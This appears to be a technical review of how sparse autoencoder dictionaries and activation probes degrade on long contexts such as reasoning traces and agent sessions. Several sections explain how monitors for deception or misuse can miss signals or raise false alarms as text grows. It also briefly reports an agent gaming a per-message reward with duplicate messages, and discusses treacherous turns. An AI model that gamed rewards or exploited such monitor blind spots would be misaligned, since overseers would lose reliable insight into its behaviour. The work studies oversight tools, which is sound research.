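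This overlap could make later tokens easier to describe, since much of each activation is already present in earlier ones. A standard SAE can't use the overlap because it encodes every token separately. If a text has been about a strike for 400 tokens, the SAE has to use latents to represent the strike again at token 401. Lubana and colleagues propose a method that separates the predictable part of each activation from the new part.

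Finally, they compared each activation with the ones 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The similarity at a given distance changed with position, which is direct evidence against stationarity in these two models.

### What SAE training assumes about position

Lubana and colleagues argue that these measurements conflict with assumptions built into SAE training. Their argument treats the training objective as a probability model. In this reading, the reconstruction error measures how well a code fits the activation, and the sparsity penalty expresses which codes are likely before anyone looks at the activation. The penalty for a whole text is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. Turning the penalty into a probability turns the sum into a product:

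$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto e^{-\lambda\,(S(z_1)+\dots+S(z_T))} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda S(z_t)},$$

where $z_t$ is the code for token *t* and *S* is the sparsity penalty. Three results follow, with a further condition for the last.

- **Independence.** The probability of each token's code does not depend on the codes of other tokens. Knowing that a "strike" latent was active at the last 50 tokens does not make it any more likely at the next one.
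- **Constant sparsity.** Every token has the same factor in the product, so the expected number of active latents is the same at position 5 and position 500.
- **Switching.** Suppose that activations near some point can vary in *m* directions, and the SAE uses *K* latents there, with *K* smaller than *m*. If reconstruction is accurate, then some activations near that point must use different sets of latents. The reason is that any fixed set of *K* latents covers only *K* directions, so the SAE has to change sets to cover the rest.

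The first two results describe what the penalty favors, but the SAE can depart from it. Even when the penalty treats all positions alike, a late token in a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary can have more active latents than an early one if the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the extra penalty. Only TopK requires the same sparsity at every position.

In the switching result, *m* is the number of directions in which activations vary close to one point, while the effective dimension measures how activations vary across entirely different texts. Growth in one does not establish growth in the other. Lubana and colleagues did not plot SAE error by position, so the link between their measurements and the Gemma and GPT-2 curves is an inference.

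### What happens when the latents run out?

A small example shows what the explanation predicts if later activations do contain more directions. Assume each activation is a sum of *n* perpendicular directions of equal strength, the dictionary has a latent for each direction, and the activation's squared length is always 64. A fixed length is realistic for GPT-2 after the first token, where the average activation length hardly changes.

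A TopK dictionary with *K* = 32 keeps only 32 directions, so it misses a share 1 − 32/*n* of the activation once *n* exceeds 32. A JumpReLU dictionary applies a separate threshold to each latent. Dropping a direction with squared strength *a*² adds *a*² to the error and saves a penalty of λ, so the direction is worth keeping only if *a*² is greater than λ, which is 1.5 in the table.

| Directions in the activation | Squared strength of each | TopK: active latents | TopK: share missed | JumpReLU: active latents | JumpReLU: share missed |
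|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2 | 20 useful, up to 12 spare | 0% | 20 | 0% |
| 40 | 1.6 | 32 | 20% | 40 | 0% |
| 64 | 1.0 | 32 | 50% | 0 | 100% |

With 40 directions, JumpReLU does better because it can activate more latents. With 64, every direction is too weak to justify the penalty, so the dictionary drops them all. Real activations mix strong and weak directions, so the change would be gradual, with the weakest directions disappearing first. But the example shows that letting L0 vary helps only while individual directions are strong enough to justify the penalty. A JumpReLU dictionary's error can therefore rise while its L0 rises, stays constant or falls.

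TopK can also be unstable when many directions have similar strengths. If 40 directions are nearly equal and k is 32, a tiny change in the activation can change which eight are left out. A latent for the topic of a text might then turn off for a few tokens and come back, even though GPT-2 or Gemma represented the topic throughout. An inactive latent late in a text is therefore weaker evidence that its feature is absent, because more directions presumably compete for the 32 places there.

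GPT-2 small shows signs of this competition. Gao and colleagues found that the same two latents were always the most frequently active in dictionaries for layer 8. One becomes stronger later in the context and is active on about 40% of tokens. The other is stronger earlier, except at the first position, and is active on about 35%. Both look as if they should be active on more tokens, and Gao and colleagues think TopK probably cuts off their lower values. The limit therefore seems to remove part of the position signal.

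### Is the fixed limit the main cause?

Gemma Scope provides evidence that a fixed number of active latents per token is not the only cause of the rise in error. Its dictionaries use JumpReLU, so they can activate more latents on later tokens, but their error in the residual stream still rises with position. Either the additional directions are too weak to justify the sparsity penalty, or the dictionaries have no latents for them. A plot of L0 by position would help distinguish these possibilities, but Lieberum and colleagues report only reconstruction error and delta loss by position.

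Lubana and colleagues' own dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B allow another rough check. They trained both TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch but lets the number vary between tokens. If a fixed limit per token greatly increased reconstruction error, BatchTopK should have much lower error than TopK.

| Text | Normalized error, TopK | Normalized error, BatchTopK | Reduction |
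|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.155 | 0.152 | 2% |
| Web text | 0.144 | 0.139 | 3% |
| Code | 0.154 | 0.149 | 3% |

The improvement is small when averaged over all positions. It could be larger late in the text, but the small average suggests that giving every token the same number of latents is not the main source of error.

A larger dictionary may not remove the problem either. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* found that larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same contexts as smaller ones, and that a linear function of the original activation can predict more than 90% of the error norm. The size of the error thus seems to depend largely on the activation, which fits Gemma Scope's finding that dictionaries of different sizes have similar error curves.

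Gemma Scope 2 moves back toward a fixed number of latents. McDougall and colleagues replaced the constant cost per latent with a penalty that grows with the squared distance from a target *T*:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{T}\,(L_0-T)^2,$$

where $L_0$ is the number of latents active on the token. With a target of 100, going from 100 active latents to 101 costs only 0.02λ, but going from 150 to 151 costs about 2λ. Below the target, adding a latent reduces the penalty, so going from 50 to 51 saves about 2λ. Training therefore encourages extra latents on simple early tokens and discourages them on complicated later ones. If later activations really do need more latents, these dictionaries should have a steeper rise in error along the text than dictionaries with the original penalty and the same average L0.

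## Can these dictionaries be trusted on long reasoning traces and agent trajectories?

There is little basis for trusting a dictionary on a whole long trace. The longest direct test described so far, on Llama-3.1-8B, stopped at 8,192 tokens, and nobody seems to have published error by position for a full reasoning trace or agent session. Researchers who apply SAEs to these traces usually cut them into short pieces first. This keeps the activations close to the SAE's training data, but it removes whatever the model would have carried forward from earlier in the text. Length is also a problem apart from reconstruction error, because even a latent that is equally reliable at every position has more chances to be wrong in a longer text.

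### How long are traces and sessions?

DeepSeek reported in May 2025 that its updated R1 reasoning model used an average of 23,000 tokens per question on the AIME mathematics competition. Agent sessions are often longer. *AgentBrew* (2026), which trains agents on records of real tool use, reports that many of these records exceed 100,000 tokens, because a single call to a database or a note-taking app can return pages of text.

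The largest published token counts for agent runs can overstate the positions that tokens reach. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, ran agents on 20 software tasks with time limits of 2 to 10 hours and counted an average of 27.2 million tokens per run. But that total includes the same text again each time the agent sends it back to the model, so an agent that makes 100 calls with a 50,000-token history uses 5 million tokens. The models wrote about 148,000 tokens per run. The context window, which ranged from 197,000 to 1 million tokens in these tests, limits a token's position.

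| Text | Length in tokens | Share covered by a training length of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 reasoning trace on AIME, average in May 2025 | 23,000 | 4.5% |
| Tool-use record in *AgentBrew* | Often over 100,000 | 1% or less |
| Full context window in *SWE-Marathon* | 197,000 to 1 million | 0.5% to 0.1% |

Agent software often shortens the history before the model reads it. In *AgentBrew*, a model summarizes each step in under 500 words, and the agent reads all the summaries plus the three latest steps in full. This lowers token positions, but after 100 steps the summaries alone could still total nearly 50,000 words.

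McDougall and colleagues suggest using Gemma Scope 2 to study unfaithful chains of thought and to check whether models are planning deceptively. They fine-tuned the dictionaries for Gemma's instruction-tuned models on chat responses and evaluated the suite on 1,024-token sequences. Good results at that length don't show that the dictionaries work 50,000 tokens into an agent session.

### When a latent stays inactive

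A "deception" latent could be inactive late in a session even when the model is being deceptive, because something else in the activation has pushed the latent's input below its threshold. A researcher may then wrongly conclude that the model is not being deceptive.

Here is an invented example. A latent for hiding an error from the user has a threshold of 2.0. Near the start of a session, a relevant sentence gives it an input of 2.5, so it is active. At token 40,000, the residual stream also contains a component of length 6 that comes from accumulated context and was absent from the SAE's training data. If the cosine between that component and the latent's encoder direction (of length 1) is −0.1, the component adds

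$$6 \times (-0.1) = -0.6,$$

and the input falls to 1.9. The latent is now inactive, although the model represents the intention as strongly as before.

No study seems to have documented this on a long trace, but wording alone can have the same effect on short text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that were much more active on reasoning traces than on web text. For 248 of these that did not seem to depend on particular words, they had Gemini 3 Pro paraphrase the passages that activated each latent most, keeping the reasoning but changing the style. They report paraphrases that cut the activation to below 5% of its original maximum for all 248 latents.

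All the passages were 64 tokens long, so differences in length did not affect the results. But style can drift over a long trace, for example from full sentences to terse notes, and a latent that depends on style would then stop activating while the reasoning continued.

### When a latent activates without its concept

The clearest case of token position making a latent activate on the wrong token is in GPT-2's layer-0 dictionary, where a latent for arrows was active on "leep" late in the context. In rotary models, misleading words are better documented than position as a cause of such errors.

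Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text in each combination of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into ordinary web text, typically three tokens in a 64-token passage. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active, though some of these effects were small. Counting only large effects, the share was 23% to 66% in the main experiments, which is still high for latents thought to represent reasoning.

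Gemini 3 Pro also wrote passages that contained no reasoning but strongly activated the remaining 248 latents. Many of those latents responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The study's standard is strict because a latent has to pass both the rewording and imitation tests, and the results do not rule out that several latents represent reasoning jointly. Still, high activation on reasoning text is weak evidence about what a latent represents.

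Agent sessions contain plenty of text that can activate a latent without matching its label. For example, a latent labeled "self-correction" that mostly responds to the word "wait" might activate on a server message like "wait 30 seconds before retrying."

### The effect of length on false alarms

Suppose a latent activates falsely on a share *q* of tokens, independently at each one. The chance of at least one false activation in a text of *n* tokens is

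$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With *q* at 1 in 10,000, this is about 1.3% for a 128-token text and 99% for a 50,000-token text. The difference comes only from the length of the text, since the latent and the activations behave the same way in both.

| Text length in tokens | Chance of a false alarm at 1 in 10,000 | Rate needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.3% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 1,024 | 9.7% | 1 in 100,000 |
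| 23,000 | 90% | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 1 in 5 million |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 1 in 100 million |

This matters whenever a researcher summarizes a text by a latent's maximum activation, because the maximum exceeds the threshold if a single token does. The threshold therefore has to rise with length. If raising it by one unit cuts false activations tenfold, then going from 128 to 50,000 tokens requires a rise of about 2.6 units, and the researcher misses any true activation below the new threshold. Setting the threshold also takes a lot of text, because seeing even ten false activations at a rate of 1 in 5 million requires about 50 million tokens of unrelated text.

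False activations are unlikely to be independent. If they come in bursts of ten, a 50,000-token text contains 0.5 bursts on average, and the chance of a false alarm falls from 99% to 39%. But the rate of false activations may rise past the training length, as it did in GPT-2.

Averaging over all tokens avoids this problem, but a short, important event then barely affects the average in a long text. A 20-token passage makes up 16% of a 128-token text and only 0.04% of a 50,000-token one.

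### Position trends that look like behavior

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes earlier work which found that coding agents' failed runs tend to be longer than their successful ones. Anything that changes with position can therefore appear to predict failure.

Suppose a latent's activation is always the token's position divided by 10,000, whatever the agent does. Successful runs last 20,000 tokens and failed ones 40,000. The latent's average activation is then 1.0 in successful runs and 2.0 in failed ones, so the average separates them perfectly. Over the first 20,000 tokens, however, the average is 1.0 in both. A plot of average activation by position would include both kinds of run up to token 20,000 but only failed runs after that.

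This effect would vary in strength from task to task. In one *SWE-Marathon* task, rewriting a robotics program, the median failed run used 9.0 million tokens and the median successful run used 2.2 million. In another, aligning biological networks, the medians were 19.5 million for failed runs and 18.5 million for successful ones. A latent that tracked only length would seem to predict failure in the first task but would be almost useless for predicting it in the second.

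Summarizing an agent's history can also cause sudden changes in latent activations. If the agent's software replaces a 150,000-token history with a 10,000-token summary, the activation of a latent that tracks distance from the start of the context could drop sharply. A researcher plotting that activation over time might read the drop as an abrupt change in the agent's state.

Labels can introduce the same confusion. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) splits reasoning traces into chunks of up to 400 words, trains an SAE on text embeddings of the chunks, and labels each chunk by whether the whole trace reached the right answer. If wrong answers tend to come from longer traces, late chunks will be labeled wrong more often than early ones. A latent for phrases like "let me check again" could then correlate with errors only because such phrases appear late.

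Some changes late in a trajectory are real. Desai and colleagues found agents repeating the same tool call many times in a row, 877 times in one case. With the Claude Code agent, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as these runs got longer. They measured this from logs alone, so a researcher who thinks a latent tracks repetition can check it against the logs.

### Short-context classifiers at a million tokens

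The closest large-scale evidence on length comes from probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The single-turn attacks in the training data were shorter than 10,000 tokens.

In the long test, attack requests appeared at the start of a huge body of open-source code, at the end, or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts were built in much the same way from ordinary coding requests and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each probe's threshold was chosen using only short prompts.

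| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
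| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The probes that average over all tokens miss nearly every long attack, as expected if averaging dilutes the signal. Attention weighting helps less than one might expect, because in a 900,000-token prompt, even a token weighted 1,000 times as heavily as each of the others gets only about 0.1% of the total weight.

MultiMax, one of the new designs, has several scoring heads and adds up the highest score each head gives to any token. This finds the attack but also picks up stray high scores, and a version with 20 heads raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts. Rolling attention, a compromise, takes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, tried about 2,500 designs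 and also arrived at some similar to MultiMax.

Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much. Activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out. Training on long prompts gave a weighted average error of 2.4% across all the tests, compared with 2.5% for the AlphaEvolve design and 2.6% for rolling attention.

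Most of the failure seems to come from how the probes combine tokens. When Kramár and colleagues switched a probe trained with attention weighting to MultiMax for testing, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 88% to zero, though its false alarm rate rose from zero to 44%. Rolling attention did well on both measures without long training data. So what the probes learned from short prompts was still useful in contexts of close to a million tokens.

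This is encouraging for SAEs, but only by analogy. A probe is trained on labeled examples to make one distinction. If long context moves the activations in a direction that the probe ignores, its score doesn't change. An SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation, so the same movement adds to its error and may switch on unrelated latents. The study also scores whole prompts, so it doesn't measure error at each position.

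### What studies of traces and trajectories have done

Three studies from 2026 show how researchers currently apply SAEs to long material. None of them tests a dictionary on one long, uninterrupted sequence.

| Study | SAE training data | Text analyzed | Error by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Gemma Scope 2, probably 1,024-token sequences | 50,000-token games in 1,024-token pieces | Not checked |
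| Venhoff and colleagues | Sentence averages from reasoning traces | Sentences and single tokens from reasoning traces | Not a criterion for choosing SAEs |
| Ma and colleagues | Mainly Gemma Scope 2, as above | Reasoning traces in 64-token pieces | Not checked |

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-235B's behavior changed as they trained it to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Each game record had about 50,000 tokens. They cut the records into overlapping 1,024-token pieces, ran these through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and applied a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with 262,000 latents. The latents therefore describe how Gemma represents the transcript and can't reveal anything that Qwen represented but did not write down.

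Within that limit, the method found real changes. The training reward included a small bonus for each message, and the agent learned to send duplicates. Latents showed that it also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Simple text searches confirmed both trends. In a comparison of two training runs, a latent for correctly ending a phase of the game began to separate the runs at batch 6, but their rewards didn't diverge until batch 9.

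Yan and colleagues also grouped related latents into 29 hypotheses about how behavior changed. For 26 of these, knowing the hypothesis significantly helped language models distinguish samples from early and late in training. Human volunteers benefited from only 7 of the 12 they tried. The samples were all 250 tokens long, so differences in length can't explain these results.

Length could still have influenced which latents they selected. They summarized each latent's activations over a game by whether it was ever active, or by the maximum, mean or sum, and correlated the result with training progress. In a long game, a latent with occasional false activations will almost always count as active at least once. Using the sum avoids that problem and, when paired with a rank correlation, produced the highest share of useful hypotheses, but the sum grows if games get longer during training. Their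 text searches partly address the effect of length, because they adjusted the keyword counts for the length of the agent's messages and still found a strong correlation with the latents.

The games were cut into short pieces, so if an agent makes a promise and breaks it 20,000 tokens later, no piece contains both events. The latents mostly picked up local habits such as royal titles and ultimatums, while language models that summarized whole games found broader patterns such as alliances against Germany. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because they took latents only from the agent's own turns. The short pieces are another likely reason, and the paper lists SAEs with longer context windows as future work. Because the pieces overlap, most tokens appear in two of them, with 512 more tokens of context in the earlier one. Comparing a token's two codes would show how much the extra context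 changes them.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained their SAEs on reasoning traces, the same kind of text they analyzed. They averaged the activations in each sentence and used tiny dictionaries of 5 to 50 latents, each meant to represent one type of reasoning step. Using these latents to decide when to steer a base model recovered about 76% of the performance gap between base models and versions trained to reason with reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap for models trained on another model's reasoning traces.

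The dictionaries were chosen by how clearly a language model could apply and distinguish the resulting categories. This does not establish whether the categories work equally well early and late in a trace. The steering also applies a dictionary trained on sentence averages to single tokens, which is a mismatch unrelated to position.

Ma and colleagues used 64-token pieces, which are well within the probable training length, so long context doesn't explain their negative result. However, the result doesn't rule out latents that activate only after several hundred tokens of reasoning.

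Token position can confound comparisons between long and short outputs. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has fewer but stronger active latents when it reasons before answering than when it answers directly. Outputs with reasoning are usually much longer, so position could account for part of such a difference. Suppressing the most active latents also made the reasoning longer, so an intervention can change the positions at which researchers measure its effects.

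Long texts would be hard to analyze even with a perfectly reliable dictionary, because the number of active latents to examine grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) deals with this by describing each turn of a conversation with a fixed number of latents.

### Can a dictionary catch rare misbehavior?

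This question came up as soon as Anders and Bloom published their GPT-2 results. One commenter was pleasantly surprised by how well the dictionaries worked on familiar text, but saw the failures as further evidence that SAEs do badly on even slightly unfamiliar input. That would make SAEs poor tools for detecting a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until it has a chance to act against its developers, or for noticing that a model learned the wrong goal. By their nature, such events would be missing from the SAE's training data. Anders agreed and wondered whether a different training method could help.

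Another participant replied that unusual behavior doesn't have to involve unusual activations. A model that pursues the wrong goal in a new environment might combine familiar concepts. For example, an agent that copies a password into a public file represents passwords, files and copying, all of which are common in ordinary text. If the dictionary has latents for these, it could describe the event even if that combination never appeared in its training data. The same participant thought it was too early to judge, because much depends on how models combine simple representations into complex ones.

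The Gemini results offer some support for both sides. Unfamiliar wording was a much bigger problem for the rolling attention probe than unfamiliar length. The probe missed only 3% of attacks in prompts of around a million tokens, so it still detected a familiar kind of request in an unfamiliar setting. But it missed 42% of short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story, compared with 9% of plain short attacks.

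The reply also addresses only some of the ways an SAE can fail in a long session. Even when the concepts are familiar, 50,000 tokens of context might change the rest of the activation enough to turn off the relevant latents or turn on others.

The first commenter still saw a use for SAEs in anomaly detection, which looks for signs that a model is processing an input in an unusual way. A high reconstruction error could be such a sign, because dictionaries reconstruct unfamiliar activations poorly. In Llama, however, the error was 12% higher near the end of ordinary 8,192-token documents than on the training data, so an alarm with a single fixed threshold could go off more often late in a session just because the session was long. To avoid this, a developer would have to compare each token's error with the normal error at the same position, measured on ordinary sessions of similar length.

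## Which changes to training or architecture reduce the mismatch?

Training on longer and more varied sequences is the most direct remedy and probably the first one to try. But nobody seems to have published a test that trains otherwise identical dictionaries at several lengths and compares their error by position. There are more results for newer designs that use the order of tokens or average over many of them. Most of those results concern which latents a dictionary learns, so they don't show whether it still works past its training length.

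### Longer sequences and mixed lengths

For GPT-2, training on longer sequences takes little compute because the context window ends at 1,024 tokens. Training the layer-0 dictionary doesn't require running the language model, because a researcher can make each training example by adding a random token vector to a random position vector, drawn from all 1,024 positions.

For models with long windows, there is a trade-off. Suppose a researcher trains on 8 billion vectors from sequences of 32,768 tokens. Every position has an equal share, so the first 128 positions supply

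$$\frac{128}{32{,}768}\approx 0.4\%$$

of the vectors, or about 31 million. That is still a tenth of Bloom's entire training set, so the dictionary could learn something from them. The bigger problem is their low weight. If error were equal at all positions, doubling it on the first 128 would raise the training loss by only 0.4%. In an agent session, those positions may contain the instructions that the rest of the session depends on. Variety also suffers, because the 8 billion vectors come from only 244,000 documents.

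Mixing sequence lengths avoids most of this. With a causal mask, the activation at position 50 is the same whether the text stops at 128 tokens or continues to 32,768, so short sequences can supply the missing activations from early positions. One way to balance the mix is to divide positions into nine bands (1–128, 129–256, 257–512 and so on, up to 16,385–32,768) and give each band an equal share of the training tokens. This requires the same number of tokens from sequences of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, and twice that number from sequences of 32,768.

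The table below compares the three choices for 8 billion vectors. The last column uses the earlier estimate of attention compute, for a model of width 4,096.

| Sequence lengths | Documents | Vectors from positions 1–128 | Share from positions after 16,384 | Extra attention work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 only | 7.8 million | 1 billion (12.5%) | 0% | 2% |
| 32,768 only | 244,000 | 31 million (0.4%) | 50% | 67% |
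| Balanced mix | 6.9 million | 890 million (11%) | 11% | 22% |

The balanced mix keeps nearly as many documents as the short sequences and wastes no activations. It still needs about 54,000 documents of at least 32,768 tokens, and packed short documents can't replace them.

Another option is to keep only the long sequences and multiply the loss on early positions by about 28, which gives those positions the same total weight as in the mix. But this puts more weight on the same 244,000 openings instead of adding new ones.

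Equal bands are not the only reasonable choice. Someone who wants the lowest average error over whole 32,768-token texts should weight all positions equally, while comparing the start of a session with its end requires good coverage of both. In either case, the dictionary has to represent more kinds of activation with the same number of latents, so its error on short text may rise a little.

### Fine-tuning an existing dictionary

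Fine-tuning an existing sparse autoencoder could take much less compute than training a new one. It was an early suggestion for repairing GPT-2's layer-0 dictionary, but no result for longer text seems to have appeared.

Some evidence suggests that adding the missing data helps with a different kind of mismatch. Der and colleagues trained dictionaries on the average activation of each conversation turn. Dictionaries trained only on assistant turns had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on user turns as on assistant turns. Training on both reduced error on user turns by 53% to 63%, and error on assistant turns stayed the same or fell. At the deepest layer tested, error on user turns fell from 0.272 to 0.101, while error on assistant turns stayed at 0.088.

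This is encouraging, but the second set of dictionaries was trained from scratch, probably on about twice as many turns. User turns also differ from assistant turns in ways that may not apply to early and late tokens.

A sensible procedure would mix new long-context activations with some of the original short-context ones, so that the dictionary doesn't get worse on text it already handles. The main risk is that latents change meaning while keeping their old labels. Freezing the decoder would reduce that risk, because each latent would still add the same direction to the reconstruction. The encoder could still learn not to activate latents falsely at late positions. However, a frozen decoder can't learn new directions, so the researcher may also have to add and train a few new latents.

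### Predicting part of the activation from context

Longer data alone doesn't stop an ordinary SAE from having to describe the accumulated context again at every token. Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, reconstructs each activation as a sum of two parts:

$$\hat{x}_t = D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) + b.$$

Here *D* is the dictionary of directions, $z_{p,t}$ is the predictable code and $z_{n,t}$ is the novel code. An attention module compares the current activation with earlier ones and combines them into the predictable code, which can use any number of latents. A standard TopK or BatchTopK step then encodes what is left:

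$$z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^{\top}(x_t - D\,z_{p,t})\big).$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty that applies only to the novel code. The term "predictable" slightly overstates what the module does, because it uses the current activation to decide which earlier ones to combine. It finds what the current token shares with earlier tokens but doesn't forecast the current token.

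On Gemma 2 2B, the method's normalized error was 0.139 on both stories and web text and 0.152 on code, close to BatchTopK's. The predictable part supplies about three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explains about 65%. The predictable code also changes more slowly. On synthetic stories, it was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events, whereas ordinary SAE codes showed little similarity in either case.

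The predictable code has no fixed limit on active latents, so on long text it could represent the growing contribution from context. But the attention module can give too much of its weight to irrelevant tokens as the context grows. If each irrelevant earlier token gets a thousandth of the weight of the one relevant token, irrelevant tokens together get 33% of the total weight in a 500-token context and 98% in a 50,000-token one. A module trained on short sequences might never have learned to prevent this. The published tests include random walks of 500 tokens and the first 350 tokens of chats, which are too short to show whether it happens.

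Training can also fail. In Llama, the novel part often took over suddenly and left the predictable part useless, until Lubana and colleagues switched the novel part from TopK to BatchTopK. In a deeper Llama layer, the predictable part never became dominant. They think this is because late layers discard context before predicting the next token.

### Favoring latents that change slowly

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, make a smaller change. They keep the usual encoder and decoder but reserve 20% of the latents for information that should stay similar from one token to the next, such as the topic. The loss is

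$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{high} + \mathcal{L}_{all} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{contrast}.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error using only the reserved latents, and the second is the error using all of them. The third compares pairs of adjacent tokens. Writing $z_t^{(i)}$ for the reserved latents' code at the current token of pair *i*, and *s* for cosine similarity, half of it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}.$$

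The other half swaps the roles of the two tokens. The loss is low when a token's code resembles its neighbor's code more than it resembles the codes of the other previous tokens in the batch. Without that comparison, the loss could be low even if the reserved latents were constant everywhere.

This adds little overhead, since training needs only pairs of neighboring tokens and can still shuffle the pairs. Bhalla and colleagues found almost no loss in reconstruction, with the dictionaries explaining 94% of the variance in Pythia-160M and 75% in Gemma 2 2B, at most one percentage point less than ordinary dictionaries. The reserved latents were also better at identifying a passage's subject.

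One variation paired each token with a random one fewer than 25 tokens earlier. Accuracy at identifying which passage a token came from rose by 11 percentage points, while accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10. Reconstruction was unchanged. Choosing partners from further back might favor longer-lasting information, but the experiments did not include distances of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

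A latent can be smooth and still be wrong. For example, a GPT-2 latent that falsely switches on at position 129 and stays on is almost perfectly smooth. The contrastive loss can't detect this error because training contains no tokens from those positions. Bhalla and colleagues also joined unrelated texts and found that some latents stayed active after the subject changed. They suggest that the language model itself retains earlier context. This is plausible, but their loss also encourages latents to stay on, so the training method could be partly responsible.

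### Learning how long each latent should last

The third approach leaves it to training to decide which latents should last. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, each latent has a sparse activation $a_j$ for the current token and a state $h_j$ that carries over from earlier tokens:

$$h_j^{(t)} = a_j^{(t)} + \lambda_j\big(h_j^{(t-1)} - a_j^{(t)}\big), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{dec}\,h^{(t)} + b_{dec}.$$

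Each latent has its own learned coefficient λ, between 0 and 0.999. At 0, the latent uses only the current token. At 0.9, it keeps 90% of its previous state at each token, so half of that state is gone after about seven tokens.

The same study compared all three approaches with BatchTopK, using 16,384 latents and about 500 million training tokens for each.

| Method | Variance explained, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Gemma 2 2B | Nonzero entries read by the decoder | Parameters, Gemma dictionary |
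|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 94% | 73% | About 20 | 76 million |
| Temporal SAE | 93% | 70% | About 20 | 76 million |
| Persistent SAE | 93% | 73% | 476 (Pythia), 560 (Gemma) | 76 million |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 91% | 62% | 2,661 (Pythia), 3,678 (Gemma) | 1.1 billion |

Temporal Feature Analysis does worse here than in Lubana and colleagues' experiments, which used twice as many tokens. Its billion-parameter module may need more data. A more lasting drawback is that its code has many nonzero entries, which makes it harder to interpret. Keeping only the 320 largest contributions reduced the variance Temporal Feature Analysis explained on Gemma from 62% to 37%. For the Persistent SAE, keeping only 20 reduced it from about 73% to 69%.

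The Temporal SAE results for Pythia also differ from the original ones. The reserved latents were less smooth than the others, whereas Bhalla and colleagues found them smoother. In Gemma, the reserved latents were smoother in both studies. The contrastive loss may therefore be less reliable than the original results suggest.

None of the three methods explains more variance than BatchTopK in this comparison. Another result in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* may help explain why. Past latents contain useful information, but simply adding a weighted copy of them removes very little of an ordinary SAE's error. Latents from one token earlier removed 0.89% of the error in Pythia and about 0.40% in Gemma, and latents from 32 tokens earlier removed 0.22% in Pythia.

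### Why stable persistence is weak evidence about length

The median λ in Pythia-160M rose only from 0.122 to 0.151 as the training length grew from 32 to 512 tokens. λ measures only how much a latent carries over, so this doesn't show that reconstruction holds past the training length.

The typical values of λ also imply a very short memory. When λ is 0.151, only 2% of a latent's state remains after two tokens. Even when λ is 0.502, the 95th percentile for the longest training sequences, only 0.1% remains after ten. Sequences of 32 tokens are long enough to learn such values, so the values should be stable whether or not reconstruction fails at position 5,000.

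The slowest latents, which matter most for long contexts, changed more, with the 95th percentile rising from 0.394 to 0.502. The median λ also varied with model size. At a training length of 256, it was 0.125 in Pythia-160M and 0.338 in Pythia-12B, so a test on the smallest model might miss effects in larger ones.

The carried state can even create a new mismatch. The state starts at zero in every training sequence, so if a latent's activation is constant at *a*, its state at position *p* is

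$$h_j^{(p)} = a\,(1-\lambda_j^{\,p}).$$

With λ at 0.9, the state reaches 90% of *a* by position 22 and changes little after that. With λ at its limit of 0.999, the state is only 23% of *a* at position 256, the end of a training sequence, but 86% at position 2,000. At position 2,000, the decoder would therefore receive a value almost four times the largest it received in training from that latent at the same activation. Few latents are likely to be this slow, but a researcher might choose those few to monitor a long session.

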